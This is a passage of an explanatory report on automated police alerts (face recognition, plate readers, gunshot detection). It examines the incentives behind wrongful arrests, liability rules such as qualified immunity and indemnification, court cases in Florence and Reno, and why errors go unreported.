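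Such measures can probably change what police do. In the 2000s the British government set police a target for the number of offences they "brought to justice". A child's caution for a minor offence counted the same as a conviction for a serious one. Rod Morgan, who chaired the Youth Justice Board for England and Wales until 2007, blamed the target for drawing large numbers of children into the justice system over trivial incidents. An arrest target for face recognition could similarly make officers more willing to act on a doubtful match, though no comparable evidence exists for automated alerts.

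Inspectors can also put pressure on officers to use facial recognition. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It recommended a rule that officers search any images against the national database before closing an investigation. The rule is a sensible way to avoid neglecting a victim's case, but a detective who skipped a search would be breaking it, and the software would search for suspects in many minor cases where the detective has little time to follow up the result.

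Staff shortages make it harder to follow up alerts properly. When the Met announced in July 2025 that it would increase live facial recognition from four deployments a week to as many as ten, it was preparing to lose 1,400 officers and 300 other staff because of a budget shortfall. A force with fewer detectives gains more from a tool that suggests suspects quickly, but it also has fewer people to check bank records or visit a suspect's workplace. Shortages can also make officers rely less on alerts, since a busy patrol may ignore one when it has something more urgent to do.

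### What vendors gain

Stanley and Yu of the ACLU argue in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (2026) that companies selling alert systems also have a financial interest in high numbers of arrests and convictions, because they "gain no marketing advantage when crime is low or people go free". They compare this with early red-light cameras in the United States, whose suppliers often received a share of the fines. Critics accused those suppliers of placing cameras where they would earn the most and of shortening yellow lights to catch more drivers.

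The comparison is imperfect, since vendors of plate readers and face recognition generally charge for the service rather than for each arrest. Stanley and Yu acknowledge that it is unclear how a company could influence police activity to its own benefit. Vendors' influence is easier to see in marketing. Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, an academic who oversaw the company's research, later told 404 Media that he had concerns about it. A police chief who has to justify a contract to the city council has a strong incentive to repeat such a figure.

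Vendors also respond to police requests, as Flock did with its alerts for partial plate matches. Flock doesn't face the consequences when an officer acts on a partial match and stops the wrong driver, so these alerts benefit both the company and its police customers until a mistake becomes public.

### Xinjiang: alerts that officials had to answer

In the cases so far, an officer who ignored an alert might have faced criticism later. In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police used a system that tracked officials' responses. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, gathered data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and picked out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and examined its code with the German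 security company Cure53.

*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes how the app could send an official to a household that had used an unusual amount of electricity. The official had to select a reason from a list, such as new appliances or renovation, and record whether police needed to investigate further. The app let supervisors monitor officials and scored them on how they completed their tasks. It also directed officials' attention to lawful habits, such as rarely socialising with neighbours or often avoiding the front door.

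An alert about a household's electricity use could be accurate and still be a bad reason to investigate the people living there. Checking the meter again would not have protected them, because the mistake was treating their electricity use as suspicious. Similarly, a plate reader can correctly match a car that police should never have listed.

A leaked government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, covers a single week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together 67 per cent of those flagged. Another bulletin from the same leak instructed officials to investigate each user of Zapya, a file-sharing app, individually and to send anyone they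 could not clear of suspicion for "training". The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication.

Under an instruction like that, an official needs a reason not to act. Clearing someone who later caused trouble could be dangerous for the official, while detaining an innocent person carried little risk, so the threshold in the decision rule would fall close to zero. The evidence of what the system required is strong, but the evidence of what officials thought is weaker. We cannot tell from the code whether they believed the flags, feared their supervisors or chose whichever answer finished the task soonest. The third whom officials did not detain that week may include some people they cleared and others they could not find.

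### Mobile Fortify: a match against a birth certificate

American immigration officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches for it in government databases. 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. Officers use it to identify people and determine whether they are allowed to be in the country, often in the street and within a few minutes.

In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, told 404 Media that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had said they treated an apparent match in the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. That would reverse the rule in ordinary policing that a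 face match is only a lead. An officer who trusted the birth certificate would be going against the agency's position, and so would take a greater personal risk.

Thompson is a political opponent of the administration and was describing what officials told him, not quoting a written policy. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, says the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration data. A high threshold should reduce wrong matches, but it does not justify ignoring a genuine birth certificate, which could reveal the wrong matches that remain.

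Officers in Oregon used the app to scan a woman they had detained and received two different names, both wrong, according to court testimony that 404 Media reported in January 2026. Because the names conflicted, no one should have treated either as definitive.

In Minneapolis in December 2025, officers detained Mubashir Khalif Hussen, an American citizen. He says he told them he was a citizen and offered identification, but they wanted to scan his face. They later released him, after he showed them a picture of his passport card. His account supports the claim that officers preferred the face-scanning app to documents, but only at first. Hussen and others sued in January 2026, alleging that officers had stopped people because of their race.

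Illinois and the city of Chicago sued the department the same month, challenging the use of Mobile Fortify among other practices. They said in their complaint that officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. In February 2026 a federal judge in Oregon restricted warrantless immigration arrests. The order concerned the grounds for arrest and did not decide how much weight officers may give to a face match.

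Arrest targets may add to the pressure. In May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, said publicly that the administration wanted at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. Government lawyers later told a court that ICE had set no quota. Officers who knew of Miller's figure could still have concluded that releasing a doubtful suspect would be harder to explain than detaining one.

Neither case is a good guide to how often ordinary police obey an alert they doubt. Officials in Xinjiang worked without independent courts or a free press to expose their mistakes. American immigration officers answer to courts, but they can detain people on warrants signed by the agency's own officials, and detainees have no right to a lawyer at public expense. A local police officer with a doubtful match usually has to persuade a judge or prosecutor before holding someone for long.

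Police departments could record whether officers responded to each alert without recording whether the person warranted that response. Los Angeles does not fully record either, and its officers do not act on most licence plate alerts. If a department began scoring officers on their response to every alert, they would have more reason not to ignore one, even if nobody ordered them to make stops.

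## Who bears the cost of a wrong alert

The person arrested bears the first losses. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts one innocent man's losses at $45,000, and Angela Lipps lost her home. To recover anything from police, an American usually has to sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims for damages against officials who violate constitutional rights. An innocent person has no claim under the statute if officers had probable cause for the arrest, however much that person lost, because the arrest was constitutional. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, but Porcha Woodruff lost her case.

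When a claim does succeed, someone other than the officer nearly always pays. This keeps the cost of a wrongful stop low for the officer, so under the decision rule it is worth acting on a doubtful alert.

### Why officers rarely pay

Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated "clearly established" law, as Reason's *Florida Deputies Jailed Her for 3 Days* (2025) summarises it. The person suing must show that the officer violated a constitutional right and that earlier court decisions had made this clear to any reasonable officer. Since Pearson v. Callahan (2009), a judge may dismiss a claim for lack of a clear precedent without deciding whether the officer violated the right. This is a serious obstacle when the technology is new. The first person whom police arrest on nothing but a face match may lose because no court has ruled on such an arrest, and the next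 may lose for the same reason. The appeals judge Don Willett called the doctrine "Section 1983 meets Catch-22" in an opinion quoted by Cushing in *qualified immunity*, a series of critical posts on the website Techdirt.

Critics argue that officers who expect immunity have less reason to check an alert. Defenders of immunity reply that officers must be able to rely on official information. An officer following a car at night cannot find out whether another force keeps its stolen-vehicle records up to date, and an officer who feared being sued for every honest mistake might let actual thieves escape.

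The defenders' argument is strongest for decisions made in seconds. In a 2022 case that did not involve AI, deputies in Broward County, Florida, jailed Jennifer Heath Box for three days on a warrant for someone else. Judge Melissa Damian denied the deputies immunity in September 2025, citing numerous discrepancies between Heath Box and the suspect and writing that they "had plenty of time to figure out their mistake". A detective with weeks to check a face match would find it equally hard to plead urgency.

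Qualified immunity ends fewer cases than is commonly thought. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 1,183 civil rights suits against police for *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017). Qualified immunity was the reason for dismissal in about 4 per cent of the suits in which defendants could have raised it. That figure leaves out people who never sued because no lawyer would take a case that immunity might defeat.

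Even officers who lose in court seldom pay, because their employers cover their damages and legal costs, a practice called indemnification. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz collected records from 44 large American police agencies for 2006 to 2011. Claimants received more than $730 million in about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers contributed in roughly 38 of those cases (0.41 per cent) and paid 0.02 per cent of the money. Half of the officers who contributed paid $2,250 or less, and none paid more than $25,000. In another 37 small and medium-sized agencies, no officer paid anything.

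Damages can't do much to make officers careful if officers never pay them. But few detectives could have paid Williams $300,000, so without indemnification the innocent person would often go uncompensated. It is also reasonable for an employer to pay when an officer relied on a database or camera that the employer supplied.

Schwartz's figures weaken the common argument that officers need qualified immunity to protect their savings, because officers almost never pay damages. Immunity can still spare them years of litigation.

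A 2020 Colorado law removed qualified immunity as a defence to claims under the state constitution but requires employers to indemnify their officers. If the employer decides that an officer did not act in good faith and with a reasonable belief that the action was lawful, the officer must personally pay up to 5 per cent of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less. An officer who reasonably trusted a record would not have to pay, but one like Chester Morris in Gunnison, who drew his gun after two searches had found no stolen car, could in principle have to.

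### Cities and their insurers

Under Monell v. Department of Social Services (1978), a city is liable under Section 1983 only if the claimant shows that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. The city cannot claim qualified immunity, but if its rules forbid arrests based on a face match alone, it can argue that an officer who made one was disobeying policy. If that argument succeeds, the city will usually still pay by indemnifying the officer, but no court will have found fault with how it runs its police.

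Large cities often pay claims from a central budget, in which case the police department loses nothing. Smaller cities commonly buy insurance or share the risk with other towns. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) found that insurers review police policies, provide training and sometimes threaten to raise premiums or withdraw cover. An insurer that covers hundreds of forces can notice a pattern that a department with one wrongful arrest in a decade would miss. It could require independent evidence before any arrest that began with a face search. But only about 17 wrongful arrests after face searches are known nationwide, so insurers have little financial reason to make this a priority.

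### When police keep what a mistaken arrest turns up

Courts can also penalise police for an unlawful search by refusing to admit the evidence it produced. This exclusionary rule is meant to deter police from breaking the law. Under its good-faith exception, courts admit the evidence if the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

In Herring v. United States (2009), the Supreme Court applied the good-faith exception to the exclusionary rule to a database error. Bennie Dean Herring had gone to a sheriff's department in Alabama to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator asked a clerk to check for warrants, and a neighbouring county's database listed one. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, they learned that the neighbouring county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier without updating its database.

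The court admitted the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that excluding it would let guilty people go free, which was justified only to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some cases repeated carelessness. The arresting officers had done nothing wrong, and the record-keeping error was isolated. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that police would keep better records if errors could lose them convictions.

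The out-of-date stolen-car records in Los Angeles are the same kind of fault as Herring's withdrawn warrant. The exclusionary rule doesn't help an innocent driver, because police find no evidence to exclude. But the good-faith exception still affects that driver, because a force that can use evidence from its mistaken stops has less reason to correct its records.

Roberts left room for a different result if a defendant proved that a system was routinely wrong, because relying on it might then be reckless. To prove that, a defence lawyer would need figures like Oak Park's, where 15 of 32 stops were mistaken, and those figures exist only because a citizens' committee counted the stops.

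### The detective in Florence

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court in eastern Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. ID Tech reports that Kilmer had used facial recognition to identify Osorio as the man who presented a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been there. Osorio's complaint alleges that Kilmer relied on facial recognition alone to identify him, and that the department's policy prohibits this and treats the technology only as a source of leads.

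Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A warrant normally protects a detective because a judge has approved the arrest, but not if the detective obtained it by knowingly or recklessly misleading the judge about something important. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that the judge would not have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

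Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, so the lack of older cases about face recognition did not end the suit. Probable cause was required long before the software existed, and a court that relies on that requirement does not need a precedent about each new product.

The ruling is preliminary, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he had more than the match to go on. He can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and can appeal against its refusal before any trial. No jury has considered the facts or set damages, and other courts do not have to follow Meredith.

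Florence's written policy may protect the city more than it protects the detective, because the city can say he broke the rules. But the Washington Post found four other arrests in Florence that were made without independent evidence. A claimant could argue that these arrests show the department's actual custom, which under Monell can count as policy even if it contradicts the written rules.

### The casino's match in Reno

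Custom is central to the case of Jason Killinger, a lorry driver who visited the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a work break. The casino's face recognition system matched him to another man. Richard Jager, a Reno police officer, arrested him for trespass and held him for about four hours, although Killinger had valid identification.

Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the body-camera recording, in which Jager told Killinger that the software reported a "100% match" and that "our hands are tied". He said that a reasonable person would compare the software's result with the photographs, including the one on Killinger's licence, and conclude that one man was using two identities. The licence should have counted against the match, but Jager treated it as a sign of further deception, so once Jager trusted the software, Killinger could hardly prove his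 identity with any document.

When Killinger's lawyers questioned him under oath, Jager acknowledged that he had received no training in facial recognition, according to This Is Reno (2026). Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the department had no policy on the technology and that Jager described a custom of accepting matches from reputable businesses as identification. He has since taken a training session and says he would not make the same decision again.

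In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its alleged failure to train officers, but she did not decide whether the city was liable. To win on that ground, Killinger must show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, a standard from City of Canton v. Harris (1989) that usually requires a pattern of similar violations. This may explain why his complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*, attributes "thousands of unlawful arrests", an unproven number, to poor training.

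The casino settled with Killinger before trial. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up his cause in September (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*). Killinger also wants punitive damages, which federal civil rights law does not allow against a city. If a jury awarded them, Jager would have to pay unless his employer chose to.

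The table adds the Woodruff ruling, in which the judge had reviewed evidence from both sides.

| Case | Decision so far | Rule if other courts followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodruff, Detroit | The detective won | A victim's choice from a line-up can justify a warrant, unless the detective knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate |
| Osorio, Florence | The suit against the detective continues | A face match alone cannot justify an arrest, and a detective who relies on one may lose immunity |
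| Killinger, Reno | The city is now a defendant | A city that lets untrained officers act on face matches may have to pay for wrongful arrests |

Together, the rules from Detroit and Florence could encourage detectives who want legal protection to hold a line-up after every face match instead of looking for independent evidence, which is harder to find. Courts could close this gap by asking whether the line-up was independent of the match.

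Reno's rule would put the cost on the organisation that decides what officers learn. One training session seems to have changed Jager's view. But a city might satisfy a court with a short course even if the course didn't change what officers did. The rule would also do little about a detective who ignored the training.

### Claims in England

England has no equivalent of qualified immunity. Under the Police Act 1996, a chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit in the course of their work, and the force pays the damages from its funds. Someone who sues for false imprisonment only has to show that police detained them, and the police must then prove that the detention was lawful.

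English courts also allow officers to rely on official records. In Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire (2001), the Court of Appeal held that an entry on the Police National Computer could give an officer reasonable suspicion even though the entry was wrong. The judges added that an officer with more time might need to make further enquiries. Alvi Choudhury could argue this about his arrest, since the officers faced no emergency.

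Awards can be modest. In 1997 the Court of Appeal suggested starting points of about £500 for the first hour of wrongful detention and £3,000 for 24 hours. Judges have since raised these figures with inflation, and claimants can receive more for aggravating conduct by the police. A force can easily pay sums like these, so although English law makes a claim easier to win, it may not make carelessness much more expensive.

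### What a vendor's disclaimer does

Clearview AI, an American company that lets police search billions of photographs from the internet, says its results are inadmissible in court. Other vendors and police laboratories attach a warning that a match is only a lead. The warning also lets the vendor answer any complaint by saying that the police ignored its instructions.

In Cleveland, Clearview's software identified Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect in the murder of Blake Story, and police used the match to obtain a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence from the search. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. An appeals court later found that the warrant application had not violated Tolbert's right to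 a truthful affidavit, according to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, a student article that criticises the decision.

The case was before an appeals court again in April 2026, when the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the ACLU and the Innocence Project filed a brief supporting Tolbert. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) summarises their argument that the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead, then removed every mention of the technology from his affidavit. If they are right, the judge who had to weigh the match was not given that warning.

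A disclaimer can still help the person arrested, because it is evidence that the detective knew the match was weak. A detective who had read that a match is not an identification would struggle to claim that any reasonable officer would have treated it as one. Disclaimers may therefore move legal risk from the company to the officer, and then to the city if it indemnifies the officer.

People have begun to sue vendors. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police accused of shoplifting in 2019 after a face search, sued the software company Idemia as well as the agencies involved, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU wants trial to prove police agency was wrong in biometrics-based arrest*. The four Maryland teenagers are suing Omnilert. These plaintiffs have no contract with the vendor, and Section 1983 applies mainly to people who exercise government power, so they usually have to rely on negligence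 or product liability law. The vendor will argue that the harm came from an officer's independent decision to stop or arrest someone.

Vendors weaken that argument when their products present results with great confidence. A screen that shows a "100% match" encourages officers to act, even if there is a warning in the small print. The reply that officers must be able to rely on official information does not protect vendors, who sell a product and know more about its errors than any officer does. If courts made vendors pay part of the damages, they would have a reason to make the warning at least as prominent as the score.

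### Do officers take the blame for machines?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea of a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which many people attributed to pilot error although the aircraft's automation had contributed to the pilots' confusion.

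Some of the police cases partly fit. Jager had no training, followed a custom his department tolerated, and was the defendant for some time before the city joined him. LaShauntia Oliver had to defend Porcha Woodruff's arrest in court, although colleagues had chosen the photograph and run the line-up. But both had more control than a pilot with seconds to interpret failing instruments. Jager had a valid driving licence in his hand, and Oliver had read the record of Woodruff's tattoo.

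Donald Bussa, the detective whom Detroit's police chief called "sloppy", fits the idea poorly because he had months to check where Williams had been. The chief's criticism was fair, but it also drew attention away from the state examiner who had picked an innocent man's photograph and from rules that Detroit later agreed to change.

Police also excuse their own decisions by blaming the machine. Jager told Killinger that his hands were tied, but nothing in the software prevented him from letting Killinger go. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that biased technology might explain his arrest, although its own investigators had compared the pictures.

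Blame does not necessarily damage an officer's career either. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the police department promoted its lead investigator to corporal after he had wrongly arrested Robert Dillon. Elish's idea helps explain why it is officers who are named in lawsuits and headlines, but the pilots and operators she studied often lost their reputations or their lives, while police officers have usually kept their jobs and had their damages paid for them.

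## Why errors go unreported

Most false alerts end without anyone doing anything wrong. An officer sees that the plate on the car differs from the one on the screen, drives on and tells nobody. Neither the supplier nor the next officer deciding whether to trust the camera learns of the misread. Errors that lead to an arrest are rarer and more serious, and the people involved have stronger reasons to keep quiet about them.

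An error can come to light in four ways.

| Route | What it needs | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reports a false alert to the supplier or the system's managers | Knowledge that the alert was false, and a quick way to report it | No clear answer at the scene; no reward for the paperwork |
| A member of staff complains inside the organisation | Enough errors for one person to see a pattern, and a manager who can act | The manager may have chosen the system; nobody has to record the outcome |
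| An insider tells a regulator, court or reporter | Evidence that outsiders can check, and protection from dismissal | Retaliation, trade-secret claims, loyalty to colleagues |
| A defendant, auditor or journalist discovers it | Knowledge that police used the system, and surviving records | Police reports that leave the system out; deleted data; refused requests |

### What suppliers hear from officers

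ShotSpotter bases its 97 per cent accuracy figure on customers' reports, so an error that no police department reported counts as a success. The company later called the figure "independently verified", according to WTTW News' *Lawsuit Alleges Chicago Police Made False Arrests Based on Faulty ShotSpotter Alerts*, but checking the calculation cannot reveal errors that nobody reported.

The effect is easy to work out:

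reported error rate = true error rate × share of errors that police report

A reported error rate of 3 per cent means a true rate of 3 per cent if police report every error, 6 per cent if they report half, and 30 per cent if they report one in ten. Nobody knows what share of errors in gunshot alerts police report. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), an article in the Stanford Technology Law Review, argues that police casework cannot supply an error rate, because the true answer is unknown. To measure one, testers would have to fire live rounds at known times and places, in realistic conditions, and count the system's errors.

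A system can also look better as its users become less careful, because the errors they miss go unreported. Suppose a plate reader sends 1,000 alerts, 100 of them false, and officers catch and report every false alert they check.

| Share of alerts officers check | Errors reported | Apparent precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 92% | 90% |
| 20% | 20 | 98% | 90% |

The camera is equally accurate in both rows. An officer who reads that it is right 98 per cent of the time has good reason to check its alerts less often, so even fewer errors are reported. Mistaken stops will reveal some of the unchecked errors, but only if somebody records those stops as errors.

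### The models Bristol stopped using

Internal complaints can work. British police forces complained that a stricter face-search threshold gave them fewer leads, and their national body reversed the change within a month. Staff at Bristol City Council also succeeded when they complained about wrong results, but they left almost no record of their complaints.

The council and Avon and Somerset Police launched a shared database in 2016 that came to cover almost half a million people. A police data scientist led the development of models that scored children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* traces what happened next through public records requests. The police wanted to score children across all five council areas in the region but could not agree data-sharing terms with the other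 councils, so they rebuilt the models on police data alone, without the school and social-care records they had previously used.

Council staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable had dropped out of the results. One wrote in an email that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than burglars. Another used to check the 30 names on each list carefully, but told reviewers it took so long "that I kind of stopped doing that". Staff described the models as "not fit for operational use", and by June 2023 the council had stopped using them.

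Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of that decision. Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the project in 2023, wanted to test the models but could not find the source code or the list of variables. Gary Davies, who ran the council's side of the project, says the models did little harm because his staff never relied on the scores. He may be right, but nobody can now check which families the models flagged wrongly or what followed. The police had built at least 23 models, and a written account of why two had failed would have helped anyone using the others.

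The police kept more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models. An auditing firm that examined them for the journalists found that a model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10 per cent for over three years. Such a model could still be useful, because very few people commit burglary and a list on which one in 12 does would be far better than chance. The force says it never deployed the model, and that an automated audit kept scoring it from a file nobody had deleted. If so, the model harmed nobody, but the force spent years producing error figures that no one needed to read.

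Avon and Somerset's website says that a dedicated ethics group reviews each data science project. The group had never met, a spokesperson explained, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. A group that meets only after somebody identifies a problem cannot find the problems that staff keep to themselves. (Liberty, the parent organisation of the newsroom that led the investigation, supports a legal challenge by a man listed in another of the force's systems.)

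### Regulators who have to be told

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) learned of bias in Britain's national face-search software about 20 months after the Home Office received early findings. In an ICO statement, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing to learn of this so late "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". Regular meetings were evidently not enough, because the officials who knew of the problem could choose what to raise. The ICO can demand information, but it had no obvious reason to demand a test report it did not know existed.

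The Home Office also has limited information about live facial recognition. PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* reports that the department keeps no record of the threshold each force uses. A Home Office source replied that forces publish their settings online, and the Met does list its threshold for every deployment. The headline is broader than the department's admission, which concerns only settings.

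A central record would be useful because forces use different software and thresholds. Most use the same software with a threshold of 0.64, while Essex and Suffolk use another company's with a threshold of 0.55, which is on a different scale. Suffolk's policy also allows officers to lower the threshold in an emergency, such as a search for suspects after a terrorist attack. Without a central record, researchers would have to collect each force's figures separately to find out whether a change of threshold had produced more false alerts.

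### Retaliation against police whistleblowers

An officer whose internal complaint fails can go to a regulator, a court or the press. The best-known evidence on what happens to such officers in the United States comes from a 2021 investigation by USA Today reporters Gina Barton, Daphne Duret and Brett Murphy. Police departments mostly refused to give them records of whistleblower complaints. The reporters instead asked whistleblowers where else they had complained, then requested records from those bodies, such as state labour boards and the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination (Popovich, 2021, *New Research Examines Retaliation Against Police Whistleblowers*). They sent more than 400 requests, and dozens of agencies fought or refused them, according to Criminal Legal News' *Crushing Whistleblowers*.

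The reporters found about 300 cases over ten years in which an officer had helped to expose misconduct. In the vast majority, the officer reported retaliation. The Hillman Foundation's *2022 Hillman Prize for Newspaper Journalism* (2022) gives examples: colleagues left dead rats in lockers, ignored calls for backup and planted drugs. Departments dismissed people on flimsy pretexts, and one whistleblower ended up in a psychiatric facility against their will.

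These cases show that retaliation is widespread and sometimes extreme, but not how likely it is. The reporters found many of the cases through organisations that people contact after an employer has treated them badly, so officers who spoke up and suffered no retaliation would seldom appear. The count also relies partly on whistleblowers' own accounts.

Surveys can include officers who have never complained. David Weisburd and Rosann Greenspan led a survey of 925 officers for the Police Foundation, an American research organisation, which published it in 2000. About 67 per cent agreed that an officer who reports a colleague's misconduct is likely to get the cold shoulder, and 52 per cent agreed that it is not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to improper conduct. Only 17 per cent thought that a code of silence was essential to good policing. Many officers therefore seem to keep quiet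 because they expect to lose their colleagues' trust, not because they approve of silence.

In another study published that year, Carl Klockars and colleagues asked 3,235 officers in 30 American agencies about 11 imaginary cases of misconduct. Most said they would report a colleague who stole from a crime scene or took a bribe, but would not report one who accepted free meals or covered up another officer's drunk-driving accident. Both surveys are more than 25 years old, and people do not always do what they tell researchers they would do.

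Neither survey asked about automated alerts. An officer who reports that a camera misreads plates is not accusing a colleague, so the code of silence may not apply. It could apply once a colleague has held a family at gunpoint because of a misread, since reporting the error would then expose the officer who failed to check the plate. If officers consider a skipped check minor, as they did free meals, most would probably not report it.

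### People who disputed the equipment

It is very hard to find documented cases of police staff, analysts or vendor employees being punished for disputing a surveillance tool's accuracy. The closest case is at ShotSpotter, which in 2023 dismissed Chris Edwards, who managed the technicians servicing its sensors, and Ginsi Robinson, who worked under him. In court filings reported by South Side Weekly, they claimed that many sensors were broken or decaying and that managers ignored their warnings. Edwards alleged that a director told him to falsify figures so that the company would not have to refund cities, and to "keep these things in-house".

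ShotSpotter sued them, alleging that Edwards began downloading confidential data, including its sensors' locations, about five hours after his dismissal, and that an anonymous Twitter account then posted some of it. The company said it was suing over the theft of data, not criticism. A California judge refused to dismiss the suit as an attempt to silence the pair, and fined Edwards $1,000 for contempt after he failed to hand over a laptop. Robinson agreed to mediation in March 2024.

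No court had decided whether the sensors were faulty or why the two lost their jobs. Their allegations also concern poor maintenance, which would mainly cause the system to miss gunfire rather than send false alerts. The case still illustrates a practical difficulty for employees, who need internal data to prove that a system is failing but can give their employer a strong claim against them by taking it.

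A case from Houston is better documented but concerns breath tests. Amanda Culbertson and Jorge Wong supervised alcohol testing in the police crime laboratory and warned that the instruments in its mobile vans were unreliable. Culbertson said the instruments reset whenever the air conditioning came on. Both resigned in 2011 and joined a college that supervised breath tests for the county. Culbertson then told a jury that she could not verify that an instrument had worked, and the jury acquitted the driver. The county later moved its contract to the state's public safety department, which had investigated the warnings and called them unfounded, and the college dismissed Culbertson and Wong.

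They sued for retaliation. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed part of their claim against the county to continue, according to Midpage's *Amanda Culbertson v. Pat Lykos*. Judge Lynn Hughes dismissed the claim in 2020, finding that the state had offered the county a better deal and that the county had played no part in their losing their jobs. *Federal Judge Dismisses Whistle-Blower Lawsuit*, a post by a Texas defence firm, quotes the judge as saying that their criticism "jeopardizes the state's ability to prosecute DWI [driving while intoxicated] cases fairly". An analyst who read that remark might well hesitate to give similar testimony about a face match.

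In the United States, the employees best placed to find errors have the least constitutional protection when they report them. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor wrote a memo warning that a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant was seriously inaccurate, and said his superiors punished him for it. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A police analyst whose job is to assess a camera's accuracy would therefore have no First Amendment claim if the department punished her for an unwelcome assessment, although a state whistleblower law might protect her.

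Cases may be scarce because few employees know enough about a tool's error rate to dispute it, or because departments usually tolerate those who do. Dismissed employees may also sign settlements that keep them quiet. The general evidence on police retaliation makes this last explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

### What defendants are told

Someone arrested after a false facial recognition match has every reason to expose the error, but first has to learn that there was a match. For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), the Washington Post asked more than 100 American police departments for records. Thirty departments, in 15 states, supplied reports and warrants from more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Reporters compared these with public court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority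 did not know that police had used the software.

Officers who used face recognition often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Coral Springs, Florida, the department attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to each search result. A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source", which was face recognition software, had pointed him to Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and said he had never been to Louisiana. Reid spent six days in jail before his lawyer pointed out that Reid, unlike the thief, had a mole on his face.

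The Post's best data on the practice came from Miami, where police logged 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only one in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the searches. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the reporters could not reach everyone, and the police said they had sometimes used the software only to find the social media accounts of people they had already identified. But the county's chief prosecutor said her office had not known of the searches in the vast majority of cases either, so it could not have told the defence.

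Some departments argue that they needn't disclose a facial recognition match because it is only a lead, and they don't list every database a detective consults. Police don't usually have to reveal a tip that started an inquiry, but a match is less like a tip when later evidence depends on it. A defence lawyer who reads only that a witness identified the suspect, and not that software chose the suspect first, has no reason to argue that the witness picked a look-alike from the line-up.

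American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence, but courts disagree about whether this covers facial recognition searches. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, accused of armed robbery, was entitled to details of the search that identified him, which could include the software's error rate and the other candidates. New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide them. Prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga, who maintains that he is innocent, pleaded guilty after four years in jail awaiting trial, so no court tested the match.

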